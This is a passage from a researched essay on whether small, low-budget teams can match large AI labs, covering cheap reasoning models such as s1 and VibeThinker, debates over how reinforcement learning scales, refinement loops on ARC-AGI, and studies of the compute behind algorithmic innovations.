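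The gain from "Wait", from 50.0% to 56.7%, is only two more correct answers on a 30-question exam. Wu (2025) found in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that scores in experiments like this rise largely because the lowest limits force the model to stop early, which hurts its accuracy, and it recovers as the limit rises. Models trained with RL can exceed their previous best when they reason for longer, and Wu argues that this is the point of using more compute at inference. So s1 reproduced some of o1's ability for very little money, but probably not the improvement with longer reasoning that made o1 important.

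### VibeThinker: small models with long training

Sina Weibo, the Chinese social media company, took the idea further with a much smaller model. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Post-training it from the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, took 3,900 H800 GPU-hours and cost $7,800. Most of the training data came from public datasets, and the company generated a small amount itself.

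The team first used distillation, but it didn't look for the version of the student that gave the best single answers. For each area of maths it kept the version most likely to get at least one answer right in several attempts, and then averaged the parameters of those versions. The idea was to give RL a wide range of solutions to choose from. In the RL stage, the team added a weight to each problem's advantage:

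weight = exp(−λ × D)

Here D measures how far the model's success rate on the problem is from 50%, and λ sets how strongly the weighting applies. A problem that the model solves half the time gets a weight of 1, and problems that it nearly always or almost never solves get less weight because the model learns less from them.

VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 70.0% for the original R1 and 31.5% for DeepScaleR, a model of VibeThinker's size from the University of California, Berkeley, that cost $4,500 to train. DeepSeek's smallest student started from the same base model as VibeThinker but scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, against VibeThinker's 80.3%. This supports the view that ideas matter, since a better recipe nearly tripled the score for a few thousand dollars. The test wasn't controlled, though, because VibeThinker also had an RL stage, which DeepSeek left out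 on purpose, and could draw on most of a year's worth of newer public data.

Xu and colleagues stress that their model cost about a thirtieth as much as R1's reasoning stage (294 ÷ 7.8 is about 38). Most of this gap comes from model size, since R1 uses 25 times as many active parameters per token. Having fewer active parameters makes small models cheaper both to train and to run.

They also argue that leaked exam questions can't explain the scores, because Alibaba released the base model in September 2024 and the exams date from 2025. Those dates rule out leaks in the base model, but the team assembled its own training data later and relied on removing any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question. DeepSeek, which used the same kind of filter, admits that this method can't catch paraphrases.

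In June 2026 the company released a larger model, with 3 billion parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scores close to models hundreds of times its size. The team started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and used unnamed "strong teacher models" to write several solutions to each problem. They trained the model first on all the solutions, then only on those longer than 5,000 tokens, for problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong at least three quarters of the time. Next they used RL on maths, programming and science in turn, including a phase that gave shorter correct answers a slightly larger reward. Finally, they trained the model on the best solutions from each stage and used more RL to improve how it follows instructions.

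The table compares it with some other models, using percentages from the same report.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba) | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | undisclosed | 95.1 | 87.0 |
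| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | undisclosed | 91.7 | 91.9 |

The team suggests that reasoning can fit into a small model because it reuses a few general skills, such as searching for a solution and correcting errors, while knowledge takes up more space because it consists of many separate facts. More reasoning doesn't supply the missing facts. When the model wrote 32 solutions per problem and checked the main claims in each, its AIME score rose to 97.1%, but its GPQA Diamond score rose only from 70.2% to 72.9%.

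Size doesn't fully explain VibeThinker's lower score on GPQA Diamond, since Qwen3.5-4B is barely larger and scored 6 points higher. VibeThinker's base model specialised in code, so it may have learned less science. The team's improvement on the 46.7% scored by its earlier 1.5-billion-parameter version shows how much the training recipe matters here too.

The best evidence that VibeThinker-3B's skill is real comes from programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026. The model attempted 32 problems four times each and passed all the tests in 123 of 128 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, the contests took place after training ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But the problems were fairly easy for current models, since ten of the fourteen in the comparison passed at least 88%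 of the time.

Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that Weibo gave neither the GPU-hours nor the cost, and didn't remove the stages one at a time to see which helped. Weibo also took the other models' scores from many sources, which don't always agree. DeepSeek reports 33.8% on GPQA Diamond for its smallest student, while Weibo's table for VibeThinker-1.5B lists 15.9% for the same student. The developers also say they didn't train VibeThinker-3B to use tools or to work as a programming agent, and much current frontier work depends on both.

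### Paid for and inherited

All these teams except DeepSeek used another company's base model, and at least two also took their reasoning examples from a stronger model. The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME, except for VibeThinker-3B, whose score is on the 2026 AIME. Costs marked "about" are estimates at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Model | Cost of the reasoning stage | Base model | Source of the reasoning | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
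|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | its own, $5.6 million | its own RL | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion student | about $5,600 | Alibaba | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| s1 | about $14 | Alibaba | Google's Gemini | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | $7,800 | Alibaba | mostly public datasets, then its own RL | 80.3 | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | undisclosed | Alibaba | unnamed teachers, then its own RL | 94.3 | 70.2 |

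A team pays only these costs if it already knows what to do and somebody else has supplied the rest. A university group could afford most of them. But the low figures don't show that it could have found the recipes, since they leave out every experiment that didn't end up in the final run. For companies that train frontier models, those experiments cost far more than the final runs.

Weibo, which employs the VibeThinker team, isn't a small organisation either. The two VibeThinker reports have only ten and nine authors, but nobody outside the company knows how much compute they used to develop the method. VibeThinker is good evidence that nine or ten people can make a small model excel at maths and code, but weaker evidence that people without a large company behind them could do the same.

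### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

These budgets might be small because RL is still at an early stage. If a little RL helps so much, a developer with far more hardware could presumably do far more of it and get far ahead. Toby Ord thinks scaling up RL will soon stop working.

Epoch AI estimated that about half of the gain from reasoning comes from the training itself, based on running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as its probable base model, an earlier Claude. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) compared the two models at equal length instead. On three benchmarks, the training added 4 to 9 percentage points and longer chains of reasoning added 15 to 45, so 63 to 92% of the gain came from length. This result rests on one pair of models, and it doesn't mean that a team could skip the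 training, because according to Ord, RL taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord (2025) compares scaling inference with scaling reinforcement learning (RL), using the two-panel chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute at inference raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore added about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL compute added about half that. Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the effect of 100 times as much inference compute.

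The number in Ord's rule is rounded, but it is in the right range. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times as much RL. A later OpenAI chart shows o1 and o3 climbing from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400. Ord also notes that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and needs about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but OpenAI hasn't published how much RL it used, so that comparison can't confirm the rule. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis says that all three models share GPT-4o as their base. If so, differences in pre-training aren't distorting the comparison, though OpenAI surely improved other parts of its post-training too.

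In Ord's view, RL looked cheap because companies had started with almost none. For illustration, if the RL for o1 added 1% to the cost of pre-training, then ten times as much RL for o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training cost. That increase of about 9% bought the same gain as using three times as many tokens on every query. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training cost, or 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had already matched its pre-training compute in July 2025.

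Ord estimates that a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL, if it came from RL alone. Each such leap took about 100 times as much pre-training, which is worth about 1,000 times as much inference and so, by his rule, a million times as much RL. He concluded in November 2025 that companies might get another jump or two in reasoning from 10 or 100 times as much RL, and that cheap gains would then end. Progress at the leading companies hasn't visibly slowed in the year since, but they have also changed much else, so this doesn't show whether he was wrong about RL.

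### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that, on tasks a model can already do with enough thinking, extra compute often helps more at inference than in RL. It adds that RL lets models do tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure and disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive.

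Epoch AI doubts the figure partly because the original chart had no numbers on its compute axes and the slopes depend on a handful of points. Ord found a later version of the chart with relative numbers, but it still has few points. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one study of RL, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute, though the study used far less compute than o1. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so a 10,000-fold increase in compute would become a 100-fold one, and RL would scale as well as inference. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small share of the cost, and that methods and training tasks have probably improved a lot since.

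Its main example on cost is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

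It says the real fall may be slower than its estimate, because benchmarks overstate the abilities of distilled models. It adds that there is probably a size below which no model can work well as a general agent, however good its teacher.

### What follows for small teams

If Ord's rule holds, a small team could make up for less RL by letting its model think longer. The rule equates 10,000 times as much RL with 100 times as much thinking, so 100 times as much RL is worth about ten times as much thinking. A team that spent $10,000 on RL could match a rival that spent $1 million on RL for the same base model by using ten times as many tokens per question. That's affordable for a research project with a few thousand questions, but not for a company answering a billion a day. Longer thinking helps only on problems that the team's model can solve at all, and the rule's estimate comes mostly from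 one maths exam.

The rule would also mean that RL stops being the main way to improve frontier models. Companies would have to go back to larger pre-training runs and much longer thinking, and they have more hardware for both than small teams do. A small team could stay close in RL and still fall behind because its base model is weaker, as VibeThinker-3B's science scores show.

If Ord is wrong and RL scales as well as inference, a small team would need 100 times as many tokens per question to match the same $1 million rival. If the rival used 20,000 tokens, the team would need 2 million, and few models can use that many productively. Most of the cost of RL is inference, so the companies with the most chips would gain the most. They could also afford the best environments, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the recent progress in RL. A small team's best hope would be a more efficient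 algorithm, like the one in Epoch AI's example, but its rivals could use that too once it was public.

Falling costs help small teams whether or not RL scales well, because Epoch AI's evidence on prices doesn't depend on it. A team that can wait a year may pay a fifth or a tenth as much for the same ability. Part of that drop comes from distillation, though, which can begin only after somebody has trained the stronger model.

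## What small teams have built on other companies' models

A team can also leave the model unchanged and write software that prompts it, tests the answers and prompts it again. Brown advised PhD students against this kind of work because better models tend to make it unnecessary. The best place to check his advice is ARC-AGI, the series of reasoning tests that came up in his conversation with Chaubard. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verifies each system's cost as well as its score.

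### Puzzles that come with a check

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and none requires specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of its tasks was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The average person scores 60%, and the leading models of early 2025 scored under 5%.

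ARC Prize keeps two sets of 120 tasks for official scores, a private set for contests and a semi-private set for commercial models. Some of the semi-private tasks may have leaked, because the companies' servers receive them during testing. Developers can also test their own systems on a public set, but those scores tend to be too high because the tasks may be in the models' training data.

The method that has worked best on these puzzles is called a refinement loop:

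1. The model studies the example pairs and writes a program that should turn each input into its output.
2. The software runs the program on the examples and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. If any are wrong, the software sends the errors back to the model, which revises the program.
4. This continues until a program gets every example right or the budget runs out.
5. The software does all this several times, runs the successful programs on the new input and combines their answers, for instance by a vote.

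Running a short program takes very little computing compared with getting a model to write it, so the software can test every attempt. If a model has a 5% chance of writing the right program on each attempt, 30 independent attempts have a 79% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95³⁰). Feedback on errors should raise that further. Repeated attempts and feedback don't help if the model has no chance of finding the rule.

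A wrong program can fit all three examples by luck and pass the check. If the rule is to colour the largest shape red, and the largest shape is also the leftmost one in every example, a program that colours the leftmost shape red will pass. If 1% of wrong programs pass, 30 attempts at a 5% success rate produce on average 1.5 right programs and about 0.3 wrong ones that pass, so 84% of the programs that pass are right. At a 0.5% success rate, only a third are. The loop therefore becomes less reliable as tasks get harder, much as Halder and Pehlevan found for imperfect judges.

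Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, each working alone, developed early versions. Berman's system evolved its solutions as instructions in ordinary language, while Pang's wrote them in Python and saved useful code in a library for later tasks. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about another puzzle solver, reports that Pang's system solved 26.0% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks and 77.1% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks on the semi-private sets.

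### Poetiq and Google

The startup Poetiq had six people, many from Google DeepMind, when it applied a refinement loop to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It did not train a model of its own, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*. ARC Prize (2025) had verified the result by 5 December 2025. The table compares the result with those of other systems of the time on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

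| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with long thinking | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |

Deep Think is Google's own method for improving Gemini 3's results with more compute at inference. It scored 14 points more than Gemini 3 Pro at 95 times the cost, while Poetiq scored 23 points more at 38 times the cost. Poetiq gained about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost, and Deep Think gained about 7.

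Part of the reason may be that Poetiq's software could detect when a program had failed, while a model that only reasons for longer has to find its own mistakes. Deep Think also seems to use a lot of compute where it isn't needed. Chollet and colleagues mention a task from the easier ARC-AGI-1 that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think solved with 138,000. Poetiq's system stops when it determines that its answer is good enough, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*.

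Poetiq reported a similar score when it ran the loop with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task. It added Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 to its system within hours of their release. A version using one of OpenAI's open-weight models scored over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task, though this was on the public set.

At $30.57 each, the 120 semi-private tasks cost about $3,700. Six junior researchers at the $350,000 a year that OpenAI and Anthropic pay would cost $2.1 million a year, more than 500 times as much. Poetiq must have run many tests while developing the system, but even 50 full runs would have cost less than a tenth of those salaries. This is one of the clearest cases of a few skilled people without much hardware beating a company that has over a million chips. They could do it only because Google had already trained Gemini 3 Pro and sold access to it.

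### What people can do for 42 cents a task

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entries have to run without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model. Their compute budget is $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

A team called NVARC won the 2025 competition against 1,454 other teams, scoring 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a task. NVARC generated many artificial puzzles to train on. It also used test-time training, in which the system adjusts a model's parameters on each new puzzle's examples before answering. The 20 cents covers only the running of the finished system. IntuitionLabs lists NVARC as a team from NVIDIA, which makes most of the world's AI chips, so it wasn't short of hardware.

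Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the prize for best paper with the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. In each of up to 16 steps, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the notes to improve the draft. This is also a refinement loop, but it runs inside a network that Jolicoeur-Martineau trained from scratch.

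*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained alone for less than a dollar, in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. The model scored 44% on the public set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Systems like these are useful for studying how to learn from few examples, but they can only do ARC puzzles, and they scored far below the commercial models on ARC-AGI-2.

Teams did much better in the 2026 contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, a result ARC Prize announced on 4 December. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, which nobody had won before.

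*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four of NVIDIA's smaller data-centre GPUs for 12 hours. Several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. All the agents run on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. To fit it on these GPUs, Frieder removed some of its parts, stored many of its parameters in three bits each and trained the compressed model to imitate the original.

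Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than any single one. Some of the jump from 24% to 91% must also come from Qwen, because contestants in 2025 had no open-weight model as good. A year earlier, ARC Prize had judged that better engineering would be enough to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-2, but that doing so cheaply would take new ideas. Contestants have now done it cheaply, and the work Frieder describes sounds more like engineering than a breakthrough.

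### How long the leads lasted

Poetiq announced its score on 20 November 2025, and ARC Prize published the verified score on 5 December. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which matched Poetiq's system on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports verified ARC-AGI-2 scores of 52.9% for the standard reasoning version and 54.2% for the more expensive Pro version, up from 17.6% for the previous model, GPT-5.1. The 0.2-point difference between Poetiq and GPT-5.2 Pro is less than one task out of 120.

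Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 into its own system. By 25 December the system had reached 75% on the public set for under $8 a task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That is about 22 points above the model's own 52.9%, nearly the same gain as with Gemini 3 Pro. The true gain is probably smaller, since the 75% comes from public puzzles and the 52.9% from semi-private ones. At GPT-5.2's price of $14 per million output tokens, $8 pays for up to about 570,000 tokens per puzzle, so the system still relied on a lot of reasoning.

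Poetiq's lead over any one model was brief, but it could regain the lead by switching to the next model. This approach stops working once the models can solve almost everything on the test. By March 2026 The Decoder described both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated. The contest winners reached that level about nine months later, though at a tiny fraction of the price.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 that month. It consists of simple video games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of them, but every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. The table shows what happened over the rest of the year.

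| Date in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | every frontier model | under 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory settings | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the contest | 72.56% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's memory settings | 100% |

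In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Two memory settings also let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations to fit the space it has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

One of the richest companies got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the benchmark's release. Small teams competed mostly on cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using one GPU for nine hours, which costs about $18 at $2 an hour. The two systems played different sets of games, but that can't explain a thousandfold difference in cost.

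### Whether the next model absorbs the gains

These results partly support both Brown's critics and supporters. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from two settings, so the software around a model clearly matters. But the settings are OpenAI's, and any customer can switch them on, so they don't give a small team an advantage.

Elaborate software can also make a good model worse. In June 2026 Tufa Labs won an earlier round of the ARC-AGI-3 contest with Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model that played the games by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team's hand-built tools hurt performance, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images. The third-place team had built a framework with a generator of possible moves and an arbiter to choose between them, but its best run had all of that switched off.

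When the labs absorb methods that small groups have shown to work, that is arguably a form of success. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues predicted that general refinement methods would move "behind the API", meaning into the companies' own products, so customers would get them without building anything. By March, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, were using the kind of scaffolding that ARC-AGI-2 had made popular.

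It's hard to say how much credit the small teams deserve for this, because outsiders can't tell how much the companies copied from them. Poetiq and all the prize-winning contestants of 2025 published their code, so companies could easily have learned from it. But the companies were also working on long reasoning, and a chain of thought that tries an approach, finds an error and starts again is already a refinement loop. If the companies did copy, small teams influenced the frontier without keeping any lead, which is roughly what Brown and Sutskever expect of small groups.

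Critics also say the gains are narrow. One objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC puzzles and might not help with real work. The company replied that the solver was specialised but its larger system was for general use. Its ARC scores can't show whether that is true. The solver carried over from one model to another, but that doesn't show it would carry over to other kinds of task. Chollet and colleagues said in January 2026 that every such system they had seen was specific to one domain, though they thought general versions were possible wherever software can check the answers.

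The companies' own gains on ARC may also be partly narrow. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the puzzles' colours correctly, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. ARC Prize believes this helps models on the first two versions of the test, but doesn't know by how much or whether the companies intended it. So although GPT-5.2 caught up with Poetiq in three weeks, that doesn't prove it had become equally good at every kind of puzzle.

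Work on this kind of software can still lead to more general ideas. In the 2026 contest, Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for a paper on giving a model a record of everything it has seen and done, which the model can search by writing code. An agent could use such a record on any long task. But a larger company can adopt the idea as soon as it reads the paper.

### What a team needs

The first requirement is access to a strong model. A refinement loop makes repeated attempts, so it needs a model that already has some chance of success. Chollet and colleagues say the model must have learned enough about the subject in training. On ARC, some open-weight models that a team can run on a single GPU now meet this requirement.

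The second is money for testing. At Poetiq's price of under $8 a task, a full run of 120 puzzles costs less than $960, and a team could test 20 versions of its software for under $20,000. Many university groups could afford that, and it's less than the RL run for R1 cost. But the cost grows with the length of the task, and agents that work for days would be far more expensive to test. GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $48,000 at medium to maximum effort. Comparing 20 versions at $19,000 each would cost $380,000, more than DeepSeek spent on the whole reasoning stage of R1.

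The third is a good checker, which is the hardest of the three to buy. ARC puzzles, programming tasks and formal proofs all come with one. The same approach has begun to work in research. In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu published a new result in quantum physics that he got using a loop in which one model proposed steps and another checked them. Faisal also mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge produced working with Anthropic's Claude. Someone with a strong model and a way to check its work can evidently do research at the highest level, though these two cases don't show what an ordinary university budget would allow.

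Most research questions have no ready-made checker. Chollet and colleagues say that building one, and collecting the knowledge it depends on, is expensive and specialised work. Small teams may have their best chance of keeping a lead in this work, because people who know a field well can judge answers that a general AI company can't. ARC Prize expects the best results on particular tasks to keep coming from such specialist knowledge, even after the general methods have moved into commercial models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a strong model and money to spare, but no proven checker.

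## Whether research output follows computing power

Poetiq and VibeThinker are single cases, so they can't show how often small teams produce something important or how much hardware an advance usually takes. Some researchers have estimated the compute used to develop methods that developers later adopted. Others have compared the number of GPUs that papers report using with the number of citations they receive.

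### The hardware behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025) made the most direct count in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He works at MIRI and wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting researchers' hardware. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers published detailed accounts of how they made them. The list includes the transformer, ways of splitting text into tokens, and methods for spreading a training run across many GPUs.

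For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models in side experiments. He also estimated the combined speed of the researchers' GPUs in trillions of operations per second. An H100 reaches about 1,000. By his estimate, the transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could repeat all those experiments in a day and a half.

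He needed both measures because nine of the innovations took almost no computation in total. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so a brief test is enough, but some of the tests need many GPUs at once. Tests of one method for splitting a model across machines used hardware as fast as 480 H100s.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with only eight H100s, and that the same was true with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His much longer list of examples supports the argument Sutskever made from AlexNet and the transformer.

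The hardware part of that finding rests on incomplete data. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations, and 14 of them fit within eight H100s. The 13 without figures include most of the compute-intensive ones. Nine of them used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP each, which would take eight H100s at least ten months. The other four would have taken less than two months. Counting those four as possible gives 18 out of 36, so the estimate of a half still holds.

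But a small team faces both limits at once. Only 14 of the 36 innovations needed less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and, as far as the figures show, no more than eight H100s. The latest of these dates from November 2023. All eight innovations from 2024 used more, and seven used over 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the total computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Each year a dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, so the cost of the experiments has roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. By Denain and Wu's pricing, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million.

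Even these figures are incomplete, because Barnett counted only published experiments. If one idea in ten works, a team has to run ten sets of experiments to get one innovation. The list also contains only methods that Meta or DeepSeek chose to use in a large model, so it leaves out ideas that looked good in a small experiment but that no large company tried. Someone had to check that the listed methods worked at that size. For a training method called fill-in-the-middle, the original experiments took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP and DeepSeek's own checks took another 8.6 × 10²². The catalogue therefore shows that many successful ideas started small, but not how likely a small experiment is to lead to one.

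There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers with plenty of GPUs have little reason to use them sparingly and could probably have found some of the innovations with fewer.

Only seven of the 36 innovations came from academic groups, including AdamW, a standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, and FlashAttention, which makes transformers run faster. Companies produced the other 29, but many of those needed little hardware, so computing power can't fully explain the companies' share. Companies also employ many of the field's researchers, and developers tend to use and cite their own work. For example, five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

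### Methods that pay off at scale

An innovation can be cheap to develop and yet worth much more to a rich company than to a poor one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this for pre-training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The group includes all three researchers who wrote the "meek models" paper.

According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that gain by training small models, of up to 29 million parameters, with and without the period's main innovations. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the ratio Epoch AI used for reasoning models.

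At small scale, all the innovations the researchers tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times. They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gain changed. Improvements made to the transformer since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. It needed 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

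Extending these trends to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 3,360-fold total gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text.

The second change shows how a small experiment can miss a valuable method. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind found that the model and the amount of text should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain from switching to the newer recipe for a training run of C FLOP:

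gain = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738 ÷ C^0.2482 + 20.3 ÷ C^0.0756)^6.512

| Size of the training run | Gain from the newer recipe |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 |

A team with one H100 could do a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP in about nine hours but would find no difference between the recipes at that scale. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the older recipe wastes about 94% of the compute. Barnett estimates that the DeepMind researchers' experiments used about 10²³ FLOP, which is more than most small teams could afford.

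Research on reasoning has a similar example. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helps only above a certain model size, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts that threshold at about 10²³ FLOP of training. The paper also reports that training models to follow instructions made them worse if their original training had used 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less. A group that tested either idea on a model with 8 billion parameters would have had good reason to drop it.

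Distillation got around that threshold. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) found that it enabled small models to reason on some kinds of problem, so the threshold applied to prompting, not to chains of thought in general.

A lack of computing power limits research on inference less than research on pre-training, because a team can test a new prompting or fine-tuning method on a downloaded model. Running a very large model still takes several GPUs.

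Small experiments can also make a bad method look good. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites evidence in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that filtering training data helps small runs but that with enough compute it's best not to filter.

The 3,360 figure is very uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues extended their trends to runs more than ten thousand times larger than any they tested. Making the difference between the transformer and LSTM slopes up to a quarter larger or smaller would give totals from 485 to 35,860. They may also have underestimated the part of the gain that depends on scale, because they counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies that put that gain at 7 and 20 and found that it grows with compute. In nearly all of these calculations, most of the gain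 still comes from methods that work better at scale.

These results are consistent with Barnett's. The transformer was among the innovations in his catalogue that took the least computing power to develop, and it has also gained the most from scale. Both facts fit what Sutskever and Brown expect of small teams and large companies.

They do weaken the "meek models" argument, which assumed that better algorithms bring the same yearly gain at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues now estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware. A developer with a small budget would then catch up more slowly than the "meek models" paper predicts, even if nobody kept algorithms secret.

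### How many GPUs academics have

In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), written for the Computing Community Consortium in the United States, Allen and Taufer report that a typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% have no budget for cloud computing. The figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University.

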